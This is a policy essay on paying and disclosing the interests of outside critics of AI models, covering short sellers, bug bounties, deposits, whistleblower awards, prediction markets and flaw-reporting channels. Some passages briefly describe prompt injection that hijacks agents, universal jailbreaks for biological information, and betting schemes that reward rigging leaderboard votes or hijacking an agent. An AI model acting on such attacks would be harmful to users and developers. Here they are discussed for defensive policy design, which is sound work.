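Rules that make investors reveal short positions appear to reduce short selling. *Revealing Shorts* (Jones, Reed and Waller, 2016) studied European countries that introduced public disclosure and found that short interest fell. *Flying under the Radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) used confidential German filings, which include positions too small for the public register, and found that many short sellers stopped increasing their positions just below the threshold for public disclosure.

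Short sellers have several reasons to hide their positions. A company can cut off a known short seller's access to its managers, and other traders can copy her research without paying for it or more easily squeeze a position they can see. If these pressures keep well-informed investors out of the market, share prices will reflect less bad news.

Those harms are smaller for a critic who publishes an accusation, because publishing already reveals her research and her opposition to the company. A rule that applies only when a critic publishes would therefore avoid most of the harm found in these studies. It would still discourage critics who fear being named, which matters for the design of the statement below.

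### How people respond to a disclosed conflict

Disclosure can also fail in a less obvious way. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another volunteer who had looked at the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. The second group's incentive was disclosed to some of the people guessing but not to others.

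| Average amounts, to the nearest dollar | Adviser's suggestion | Final guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by about $4 more. The people guessing trusted them less, but took less than an extra $3 off the suggestions, so their guesses went up. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the distrust they expected. They may also have felt that the warning made it fair to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reported further experiments with similar results.

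Other researchers found conditions under which disclosure works better. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped reduce bias when people could punish advisers. In *Disclosing Conflicts of Interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that the harmful effect faded when participants gained experience and advisers had reputations to protect. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it.

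The coin experiment is a fairly harsh test of disclosure. The people guessing had no way to check the advice, and most of them would never deal with the adviser again. A hospital that reads a vendor's report can run the vendor's prompts itself and tell other hospitals if the claim fails. Disclosure is probably safer there, though a vendor that has disclosed that it sells a filter might still feel freer to exaggerate a minor leak.

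Readers can also discount work too heavily because of who funded it. In a 2012 experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug if the summary named a drug company as the funder rather than the US National Institutes of Health. They marked down company-funded trials about equally whether the methods were rigorous or weak. Company funding was a reason to check the methods more closely, and the doctors could have done so because the summaries described them.

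A reader has no good way to turn a critic's conflict of interest into a percentage to subtract from its findings, so disclosure is most useful for deciding what to check. For example, if the critic is a vendor with a bet that expires on Friday, a reader might wait until Monday before acting on any claim the vendor hasn't backed with evidence.

### What the rules for AI evaluators ask

Standards for testing AI models have so far focused on evaluators who work with a developer's cooperation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. These conditions suit an appointed auditor, but a short seller could be fully independent of the developer and still have a large financial interest in the result.

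A rival developer could perfectly follow the advice on method from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and still publish only the comparison it won. Critics should therefore disclose their methods and their interests separately, because good answers about one don't make up for missing answers about the other.

Some rules go beyond disclosure and exclude interested critics. The EU's Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Under Article 40, applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent from commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A separate provision gives a wider group, including nonprofits, access to already public data, but they too must be independent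 from commercial interests.

These rules apply to platforms and search engines, not to AI models as such, but they are an obvious template for a law on access to models. The independence test makes sense for private user data. A short seller with that access could trade on what she found, a rival could copy trade secrets, and the users never agreed to either.

The drawback is that the rule excludes the people with the strongest financial reason to look for faults. A security vendor can't use this route to check whether a platform's recommendation system promotes fraud, even if the vendor has the best tools for the job. The test also doesn't remove every interest, since academics and campaign groups can gain from an alarming result without a commercial interest.

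Denying critics with conflicts of interest access to private data is easier to justify than ignoring their finished reports. If a short seller uses an ordinary account to prove that a model leaks documents, a regulator would be foolish to ignore the proof just because the short seller couldn't have qualified as a vetted researcher. For critiques made with public access, it is enough to require disclosure of interests and then test the claim.

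### A model statement for a critique of an AI model

A useful disclosure would cover more than shares, because most critics of AI models have other interests. The example below is for Quillfeather, a security vendor which has reported publicly that an assistant made by Ostrel, a listed developer, leaks patients' records. Both companies are invented.

| Item | Quillfeather's statement, 2 December 2026 |
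|---|---|
| Positions | Quillfeather has no position in Ostrel. Its founder owns put options that would gain about $400,000 if Ostrel's shares fell 10%. |
| Exit plan | The founder intends to sell at least three quarters of the options within two trading days of publication. |
| Funders | Corrie Point Capital, a hedge fund, paid $90,000 of the $120,000 cost of testing. It read a draft on 27 November. It says it is short of Ostrel but has not told Quillfeather the size of its position. |
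| Customers | Denholm AI, a competitor of Ostrel, provided 8% of Quillfeather's revenue in the past year. Denholm did not see the report before publication. |
| Rival or related products | Quillfeather sells a filter, at $30,000 a year, that it says would stop this leak. It does not make an AI model. |
| Litigation | The founder is a paid expert for patients who are suing Ostrel. Her fee does not depend on the outcome. |
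| Access terms | Quillfeather tested through an ordinary paid API account. Ostrel gave it no special access and had no right to review the report. |
| Prior notice | Quillfeather told Ostrel about the leak on 2 November. Ostrel acknowledged the message on 4 November and has not said whether it has fixed the fault. |

The amounts and dates make this disclosure useful. "The author may have a financial interest" would be true whether the founder had one share or $400,000 at stake. With the figures, a reader can work out how much of the gain depends on the report being right. If the shares fall 10% at once and an independent test takes two weeks, the founder will have taken about $300,000 before anyone knows whether the leak is real.

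The most worrying entry is in the row on funders. Corrie Point paid for most of the work, saw the draft early and has a bet of unknown size. Quillfeather can't disclose the size because it doesn't know it, but it could have refused the money unless Corrie Point revealed its position. Readers should assume the bet is large, because a fund with a trivial position would have little reason to hide it.

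Some entries count in Quillfeather's favour. It gave Ostrel 30 days' notice, and Ostrel could not alter the report. The statement on access also shows a limit of the findings, because Quillfeather tested the API and hospitals use the finished product. A critic with special access would need to say whether the developer could delay publication or remove passages.

Critics should write "none" where an item doesn't apply instead of leaving it blank. A blank could mean that the critic has no such interest or chose not to mention it, and under the US rule a pure omission may carry no penalty. A false "none" is a lie that trading records, invoices or court filings could expose. The experiments suggest that penalties are part of what makes disclosure work, so the form should ask for answers that can be proved false rather than vague warnings.

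A critic's interests can also change after publication, so she could promise to update her disclosure statement for 90 days whenever she opens or closes a position, signs a customer because of the report or joins a lawsuit. The original, dated version should stay online so readers can compare what she planned with what she did.

It may be too much to ask a critic to name a funder who reasonably fears retaliation or a lawsuit. The critic could instead identify the funder only by its interest, for example as "a direct competitor of Ostrel", and give the name in confidence to whoever is assessing the report. Canada's guidance for AI evaluators suggests a similar approach to prompts that attackers could copy. The critic should still disclose the size of an unnamed funder's interest, since readers need the amount more than the name.

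The disclosure statement should appear near the top of the critique, in ordinary type, and any press release or social media post that repeats the accusation should link to it. Left's disclaimer did little to inform people who saw only a tweet. The developer's defenders should fill in the same form. For example, Gray Swan should disclose its link to OpenAI's board beside its ranking, whether OpenAI's model ranks high or low.

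## Paying outsiders for findings

Readers can learn from a disclosure statement who paid for a critique. People who want more true critiques can also help pay for them. The table compares four ways an outsider can earn money from a true finding.

| Source of the money | Who decides that the finding is true | What earns more | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short position | Investors, often before anyone has checked | Severity and publicity, because both can lower the share price | Faults at unlisted developers, or too small to move a share price |
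| A bug bounty from the developer | The developer | Severity, as the developer rates it | Faults outside the programme's scope, or that someone else reported first |
| An award from a public body | The agency or a court | A larger penalty | Faults that break no law or lead to a small penalty |
| A prize or fund from third parties | Judges whom the funders choose | Whatever the funders care about | Whatever the funders overlook |

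A short seller profits from a true accusation only if people read it, but a bounty hunter can be paid in full without the public ever hearing of the fault. A bounty therefore suits a leak that the developer is willing to fix. It works less well for a fault that the developer has known about and ignored, because the developer would be judging a complaint against itself.

### What AI developers pay for

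AI developers pay most for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that lets an intruder into other people's accounts. OpenAI offers up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its main products, $100,000 for an exceptional one and as much as $172,000 including bonuses, as Pogorelec reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Part of the bonus depends on the quality of the report, which is sensible because a reliable demonstration saves the developer's engineers time.

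OpenAI pays much less for faults in how its models behave. It launched a separate safety bounty in March 2026, with a maximum reward of $7,500, according to the technology journalist Tom Quinn. Its rules (OpenAI, 2026) cover prompt injection, in which text planted somewhere such as a web page hijacks someone's AI agent. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also some dangerous attacks. If a planted text hijacks 10% of the agents that read it, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents can expect to hijack 100 of them.

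Jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, don't qualify for that programme. OpenAI and Anthropic do have private programmes for universal jailbreaks (single techniques that work across a wide range of questions), but the programmes focus on dangerous biological information. In July OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, and the company alone decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to count.

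Google launched an AI bug bounty in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (where a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend), but Google still encourages people to report them.

When OpenAI made a similar exclusion in 2023, leaving model safety out of its first bounty, it wrote that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. An engineer may be able to close a hole in a login page in an afternoon, but nobody can patch a tendency to give bad medical advice that way. Still, a hospital could use evidence of that tendency to supervise the model more closely, so the evidence is worth paying for even if the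 tendency is hard to fix.

Most of the critiques of AI models described earlier would have earned nothing from these programmes. For instance, the nonprofit that caught chatbots giving wrong voting information had not found a way to hijack an agent or extract restricted biological information. The published rules also include no payment for measuring how often a fault occurs in ordinary use.

Testers who work outside a bounty may even be penalized. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described how developers' terms of service made researchers afraid of losing their accounts or being sued, which gave some a reason to study less sensitive faults. The evidence came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

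The biology programmes also require secrecy. Anthropic's participants need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but these agreements can also stop researchers from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness, or from telling the public how long a fix took. Researchers who need to publish may prefer to look for other faults.

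Both developers also choose who can take part, so a participant is more like an appointed auditor than an independent critic, except that the pay depends on finding something. Under OpenAI's April terms, only the first person to get answers to all five test questions with one prompt could claim the full $25,000.

### What happened to curl's bounty

For those who run a bounty program, checking false reports can be a greater burden than paying the rewards. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, used to pay $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one report in six once described a real flaw, but only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026. If each report takes three hours to check, finding one real flaw went from taking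 18 hours to taking between 60 and 90.

People were submitting AI-written reports they hadn't checked. One report in May 2025 included convincing but fake test output and described a function that didn't exist in curl. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. He said "every report is labeled critical" because reporters hoped for a $10,000 reward.

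curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. By April the false reports were no longer a problem, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. About 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, roughly the share before the flood, although reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025.

AI tools were improving over the same months, and people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, so we can't conclude that the money had attracted the junk. On the other hand, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October because "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google had been offering up to $31,337 while curl was offering nothing. Money may explain some of the difference,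 but we can't tell how much from two cases.

curl's maintainers now have more good reports than they can handle. They refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, as Stenberg (2026) describes. Since 26 October they have handled minor flaws in public, partly so that more people can help.

In November an automated scanner run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in a single email. Stenberg writes that the maintainers agreed 41 were real problems but counted only five as vulnerabilities. As with the pacemakers and the AMD chips, the claims that problems existed were much more accurate than the claims about how serious they were. The same scanner had already helped an Anthropic researcher find one of the worst flaws in curl in years, without a bounty. Anthropic sells AI models and gains from showing what they can do, so publicity can sometimes motivate research when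 a bounty doesn't.

If a developer pays more for severe flaws, the reporter has a reason to overstate a flaw's severity and the developer has a reason to understate it. Someone independent of both should therefore settle disputes about severity.

### Asking for a deposit

A payer can discourage careless reports by asking for a deposit, which the reporter gets back with the reward only if the finding is right. A reader who commented on Brockmeier's article suggested a version of this for curl, in which people would pay $10 to submit a report and receive $20 if the bug was real.

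Let *R* be the reward, *D* the deposit, *c* the cost of preparing the report and *p* the reporter's own estimate of the chance that she is right. Her expected gain is

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *c*

so submitting is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*D* + *c*) / (*R* + *D*)

With a $10,000 reward, a $500 cost and no deposit, an outsider should submit a finding whenever her chance of being right is above 5%. A $1,000 deposit, which she loses if she is wrong, raises that threshold to 1,500 / 11,000, or about 14%.

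Deposits matter more when AI has made reports cheap. If no deposit is required, a report that costs $5 to produce is worth submitting even with a one in 2,000 chance of being right. A $1,000 deposit raises that threshold to about 9%, and even a $100 deposit raises it to 1%.

A payer who wants a particular threshold *t* can rearrange the formula to find the deposit:

*D* = (*tR* − *c*) / (1 − *t*)

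For a threshold of one in six, with the original $500 cost, the deposit would be $1,400.

A single deposit for every report would discourage people from reporting minor flaws. If the reward is $500, the report costs $5, and the reporter loses a $1,000 deposit when she is wrong, she has to be 67% sure she is right to break even. A deposit of 10% of the reward she claims would be better, which is $50 for a minor flaw and $1,000 for a critical one. She would then have to be only about 10% sure of the minor flaw. If she also lost part of the deposit for badly overrating a flaw, she would have less reason to call everything critical.

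The formula depends on what reporters believe, and some of them are overconfident. Stenberg thinks many people sincerely expect an AI to find a security problem if they ask it to. A deposit might not stop such a person's first false report, but it would make repeated false reports expensive.

The developer shouldn't keep the lost deposits, because it would then earn $1,000 each time it rejected a report. The money could go to a charity instead. Mistaken rejections also discourage good reports. If the developer wrongly rejects one true report in five, the 14% threshold rises to 17%.

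A hedge fund could easily afford a $1,000 deposit, but many students and researchers in poorer countries couldn't, particularly if a decision took months. Someone who can't risk losing the money may not report a finding even if she is 80% sure of it. The payer could waive the deposit for anyone with two confirmed reports, and universities or nonprofits could pay it for newcomers they trust. Waiving it for everyone's first report would be simpler, but people could open new accounts to keep avoiding it.

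The payer could also return the deposit after an honest mistake and keep it only if the reporter invented evidence or never ran the test. That would be fairer to careful reporters, but someone would have to decide which mistakes were honest. Nobody should have to pay a deposit to report an urgent danger.

### Awards from public bodies

The SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case, even if they don't work for the company they report. Their "original information" can be their own analysis of public documents if it reveals something that isn't generally known. Awards are available only when the penalties exceed $1 million (SEC, *Claim an Award*), and they range from 10% to 30% of the money collected.

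One outsider received $750,000 for a detailed analysis that led to a $5 million fine against the New York Stock Exchange and its parent company, according to Carlton Fields' *Veil Parted on SEC Whistleblower Award*. The award was 15% of the fine.

A much larger award, $14 million, went to the short seller Carson Block, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Carson Block Sues Ex-Researcher Over SEC Whistle-Blower Claims* (2022). In 2011 his firm accused Focus Media, a Chinese advertising company, of fraud, and the SEC later took enforcement action. Kevin Barnes, a former researcher for Block, sued him for a share of the award. Block called the claims meritless, said they had delayed the payment, and sued Barnes for defamation in August 2022.

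According to Law Street Media's *Whistleblower, or Opportunist?*, Barnes had not filed the SEC's official form for tips, but Block had followed the instructions. Block said in his lawsuit that he had not yet received any of the money. He also accused Barnes of tipping off a hedge fund before the report came out. An agency could avoid some disputes like this by asking people, when they submit a finding, who worked on it and how they would split an award.

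The SEC decides whether to pay an award, so an outsider doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill or the share price, or alarm the public. But a short seller can collect an award on top of her trading profit, so she may still have an incentive to exaggerate in public.

An award is also too uncertain to fund much research on its own. The SEC took enforcement action after about 6% of the short reports that Brendel and Ryans studied. If a finding has a 6% chance of leading to a $5 million penalty, and the award is 15% of the penalty, the expected award is $45,000. The researcher has to pay for the work up front and may wait years for the money.

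No AI law passed in 2025 or 2026 appears to offer outsiders anything similar. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. It also lets the public report critical safety incidents to a state office but doesn't pay for the reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors from retaliation but not reward outsiders.

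The SEC's programme might cover some faults in AI models now that Anthropic and other developers have traded shares. If a listed developer told investors that its model didn't leak documents, an outsider with proof that the developer knew otherwise could report it for securities fraud. She would earn nothing for reporting an equally harmful leak that the developer hadn't misled investors about. To pay for such findings, a public body would need a fixed scale of rewards that didn't depend on a fine.

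### Paying people who find nothing

Bounties and awards pay only people who find a fault. Bova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that this can drive good auditors away. In their model, a government licenses private auditors and requires every AI company to use one. A careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one catches none. Companies can tell the two apart but the government can't, and many companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful.

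The table shows each auditor's profit from such a company. Being careful costs 1 unit, and the government's payment is 1.2 units.

| When the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only when the auditor catches an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, but it takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

If the government always pays, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one because she saves the cost of doing the job well. Paying per catch doesn't help, because the company behaves safely when a careful auditor is watching. She deters unsafe behaviour but has nothing to catch, so she loses money. Only the third arrangement makes careful work more profitable than careless work.

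Bova and colleagues simulated auditors and companies that copied their more successful peers. Paying auditors for each fault they caught had almost no effect on safety. Taking back payments when auditors missed a fault led many, but not all, of them to become careful. This worked less well when companies were unsafe regardless of who audited them, because even a careful auditor missed 40% of the unsafe companies and could lose her payment too.

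The model fits bug bounties only loosely. Many faults in AI models are accidents, so having a good tester around doesn't prevent them. Each new model can also bring more faults, so bounty hunters are unlikely to run out of things to find soon. The model also assumes that the government eventually learns about the faults that auditors missed, which requires a good system for monitoring AI incidents.

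Curl's experience suggests that paying every outsider who claims to have looked and found nothing would be a mistake. A third-party fund could instead pay a smaller number of people whose work it had checked. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on a contract from the company it was judging.

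The companies would still supply most of the money, and they might threaten to stop if the results embarrassed them. A legal duty to contribute would reduce that risk. Prizes from other funders can be biased too. A developer could pay only for faults in its competitors' models, and the overall picture could be misleading even if every winning entry were true.

A fund and a bounty could work well together. The fund would pay selected assessors whether or not they found a fault. The bounty would go to any outsider who proved that the assessors had missed one, and the assessors would then have to return part of their fee. Bova and colleagues found that taking payments back from auditors had less effect when those auditors were also paid partly per catch, but here the bounty would go to different people.

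### Betting on AI models

Prediction markets give outsiders another way to profit from what they know. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an independent laboratory finds that a model leaks patients' records in more than 1% of ordinary requests. A tester who has found the leak is 90% sure the laboratory will confirm it. If each contract costs 30 cents, she can buy 10,000 for $3,000 and expect a profit of $6,000.

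If she has to hold the contracts until the result, her bet works like a deposit. She loses $3,000 if she is wrong and gains $7,000 if she is right, so she should buy only if she thinks the chance of confirmation is above 30%. But most markets let her exit early, as a short seller can. She could buy at 30 cents, publish a false accusation, sell at 60 cents and double her money before the laboratory runs the test.

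The wording of the contract also matters. A contract that pays out when a developer withdraws a model rewards people for causing alarm, because the developer might withdraw a harmless model to calm the public. A developer's employee could also bet against a withdrawal and then argue for delaying it.

Bettors could influence some results directly. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket have bet on which company would lead the Chatbot Arena ranking, which depends on visitors' votes. By the usual rating formula, if a model has won half of 20,000 votes against similarly rated models, about 290 extra votes in its favour would raise its rating by five points. The models are anonymous, but voters can sometimes identify a model by asking it, as Singh and colleagues did. Someone with a large enough bet could find it worthwhile to pay for false votes, unless the site detected them.

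A contract on whether someone will hijack a company's AI agent before June would be more dangerous, because a bettor could carry out the attack herself. Her winnings would act as a bounty, but she wouldn't have to warn the developer or limit the damage.

The safest contracts would depend on a test that no bettor could affect. The laboratory could forbid its staff to bet and draw the test prompts at random after betting closed. Limiting the size of each bet would reduce the temptation to cheat, but also the amount an honest tester could earn. Her expected profit of $6,000 may already be less than the cost of her tests. A sponsor could add money to the market, but nobody could bet on a fault until somebody had thought of it and written a contract about it, so testers would earn nothing for finding unexpected faults, which may be the most valuable ones to find.

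## Receiving, testing and publishing an outsider's report

An outsider with a finding needs somewhere to send it, and whoever pays for it needs a way to check it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models and found little consistency. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes.

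A channel built with interested critics in mind would take each report through eight steps: intake, a dated record, triage, reproduction, notice to the developer, a deadline, publication and correction.

### Who should run it

| Operator | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system and can start on a fix the same day | Judges complaints against itself, and has little reason to warn competitors |
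| A public body | May have the power to demand logs | Can be slow, and may have a political interest in the result |
| An independent clearing house | Can handle a fault in several companies' models and treat them all alike | Needs funding, can't force anyone to answer, and may face lawsuits over what it publishes |

Reports of a bug that lets intruders into customers' accounts are probably best sent straight to the developer, because speed matters most and the developer wants to fix it. A clearing house is better for disputes about how a model behaves. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws for decades and has begun to handle AI. A clearing house would still need a regulator's backing, because if a developer ignores it, the most it can do is publish that the developer didn't respond.

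### Intake, record and triage

Critics should enter each claim separately on the intake form, along with the prompts, the dates and their disclosure statement. Long forms put people off but save work later. FLARE-AI, the open-source form that Longpre and Zhu's team built after their survey, has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. Developers told the team they need to know the model's version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms identify the system only by the model's name.

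The form should also include a question about whether the critic has published the claim or is about to, because a critic who, like a short seller, plans to publish tomorrow leaves very little time to handle the report. Only CERT's and Google's forms included this question. The form should also stop people from uploading sexual images of children that a model has produced, since possessing them can be a crime even for someone reporting the fault.

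The channel then stores the report unaltered, with the model's saved answers, and gives the critic a dated receipt. It can also publish the report's hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing one word changes the code, but nobody can practically recover a long text from it. Readers can later confirm that the critic didn't change her predictions after the event. The dates also let a regulator compare anyone's trades with what they knew at the time.

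Staff who receive reports could estimate the potential harm themselves, without seeing who sent each report, and start with the claims that are dangerous and easy to test. Handling reports in the order they arrive is fair, but an urgent danger could wait behind a hundred worthless reports. Ranking them by the severity that critics claim rewards exaggeration.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes automated verification, which could save staff time. If each of 100 reports takes three hours to check, and a program that reruns the prompts rejects 80 false ones, staff spend 60 hours instead of 300. But a program may miss a fault that appears rarely or only in a long conversation, so a critic whose report is rejected should be able to ask for a human check, perhaps by paying a deposit.

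### Reproduction

The validator who repeats the test should have no recent contract with the critic, the developer or their competitors, and no bet on their shares. The channel should pay her the same fee whatever she finds. She can report the claim as "reproduced", "not reproduced" or "could not test". Without the last option, a critic who withholds the prompts would get the same verdict as one whose claim failed the test.

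Some disputes will remain even after a successful test, because the developer may accept that its model gave an answer but deny that the answer was a fault. Cattell and colleagues suggest that an independent panel decide these disputes. The panel could also settle arguments about severity.

Telling the developer about a report before the validator has finished protects users sooner, but the developer could then quietly change the model and leave the validator with nothing to reproduce. Giving the validator a few days' head start is a reasonable compromise. If people are in immediate danger, the channel should tell the developer at once and rely on the saved answers.

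### Notice, deadline and reply

The notice should contain everything the developer needs to repeat the test. It is harder to decide how long the developer should have before the report is published. CTS Labs gave AMD 24 hours, while the usual period in security research is 90 days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary EU code for developers of the most capable AI models, bars developers from delaying certain evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

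Two weeks may be enough for a fault the developer can fix on its own servers, but one that requires retraining could need 90 days. The channel should decide on any extension and publish early if attackers are already using the flaw. Developers would have little reason to object, since OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it to publish flaws in other companies' products if the vendor hasn't acted diligently after being told.

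Brendel and Ryans found that companies targeted by short sellers publicly denied 28% of the reports in their sample but gave investors additional information after only 12%. Companies responded to 52% of reports when the share-price reaction was in the worst quarter, and to 24% of the rest. An AI developer whose share price hasn't moved, or that has no traded shares, may therefore see no reason to reply, but the channel's deadline should still apply.

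To get more than a denial, the channel can ask specific questions:

- Does the fault exist in the version the validator tested?
- Which other versions and products have it?
- How often does it occur, and how did you measure that?
- What will you change, and by when?

The developer can point out errors before publication and add its own statement, but it can't veto the report. If it doesn't reply, the channel should print "no reply by 22 March" and not "the developer did not dispute the claim", because innocent companies also have reasons to stay silent. A reply draws attention to the accusation, and an error in the reply can create legal liability.

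### Publication and correction

The channel publishes the critic's claims, her disclosure statement, the validator's result and the developer's reply on one page. It leaves out prompts that would help attackers.

If the validator couldn't reproduce the fault, publishing the accusation might harm an innocent developer. But if failed claims leave no public record, a critic can submit ten and advertise only the one that was confirmed. The channel could keep the failed claims private and publish the critic's totals, which here would be one confirmed claim out of ten.

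The channel should put corrections at the top of the original page, with the date, and keep the old wording visible. It should send them to everyone who received the original. It should correct errors in developers' replies as well as in critics' claims.

### Trading during the notice period

US law generally lets people trade on what they discover through their own research. A critic who finds a leak using an ordinary account could therefore short the developer's shares, report the leak and wait for the price to fall. The investors who buy from her wouldn't know about the leak. If the developer then tells her in confidence that the leak affects three more products, trading on that information could be insider trading.

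The channel could refuse reports from anyone with a bet. That would remove the motive to alarm investors, but short sellers would publish without giving notice, as Muddy Waters did.

A milder rule would freeze the bet. The critic declares her position at intake and can't add to it, or close it at a profit, until two trading days after publication. This is still expensive for her, because the price can move for other reasons while she waits. Typical price movements grow with the square root of time. If a share typically moves 60% in a year, it moves about

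60% × √(45/365) ≈ 21%

in 45 days. On a $10 million position that is $2.1 million in either direction, three times the $700,000 she could expect from a 7% fall. With 14 days' notice, the typical movement is still about $1.2 million. She may also earn less if the developer fixes the fault in time, which gives her a reason to describe it vaguely.

Disclosure alone is less of a burden on the critic, but it is also less effective. If the channel announced her bet during the notice period, investors and attackers would learn that the developer had an unfixed fault. If it kept the bet secret until publication, the disclosure would come too late for the people who had traded with her.

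A short deadline gives everyone less time to trade on the fault, including people who hear about it through a leak. But it can leave users with a hurried fix or none. The best combination is probably a trading freeze, a confidential declaration of interests that becomes public with the report, and the shortest deadline that allows a proper repair. A critic who rejects those terms can publish elsewhere, without the channel's validation.

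The developer's staff can also trade before a report is published, and they have better information. Intel's chief executive sold a large block of shares in November 2017, months after Google had told the company about serious flaws in its processors and weeks before the public learned of them. Intel said the sale was unrelated. In 2019 a US court sentenced a former Equifax executive to four months in prison for selling shares before the company announced a data breach.

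Insider trading law already covers such sales, so the channel mostly needs to make them easier to detect. It can require the developer to record who learns of the report and when, and to bar those people from trading until publication. The ban should also cover competitors' shares and prediction markets. The same rule should apply to the channel's own staff and validators.

### When several developers share a fault

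A technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Longpre and Zhu's team found little evidence that developers pass reports of these techniques to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company.

A clearing house could distribute the reports instead. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that developers and agencies subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of a Llama model. The validator could also run the test on similar models that the critic didn't mention. This would be particularly useful when the critic is a rival developer whose own model has the same fault.

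Telling more companies about a fault makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company told has a 2% chance of leaking it in any week. Over four weeks, the chance of a leak is about 8% with one company and 38% with six. The channel can reduce the risk by sending each developer only the evidence about its own model.

All affected developers should have the same publication date. Otherwise the first to fix the problem could announce it, and attackers would know what to try on the others. One slow developer shouldn't be able to delay publication indefinitely, so the channel should allow at most one short extension.

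Companies that build products on a model need to know about its flaws too. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in an API affects every company using it. A hospital that can protect itself by restricting access should probably hear early, even if the developer hasn't finished fixing the flaw.

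Each additional company that receives a report could also sue the researcher. GitHub, a code-sharing platform, passes details of a report to an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action. A clearing house could copy this rule.

### Legal risks to researchers

The most common penalty may be losing an account. When Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024, they knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

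Breaking the terms of service can also lead to legal action. In the US, a developer might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorized access to computers, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The DMCA is riskier for interested critics than for others, because a wilful violation for "private financial gain" can be a crime.

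A lawsuit can harm critics even if they eventually win. St. Jude's defamation suit over claims about its heart implants lasted 17 months. X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group reported on hate speech there. X mainly claimed that the group had broken the network's terms in collecting data. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech, and X appealed.

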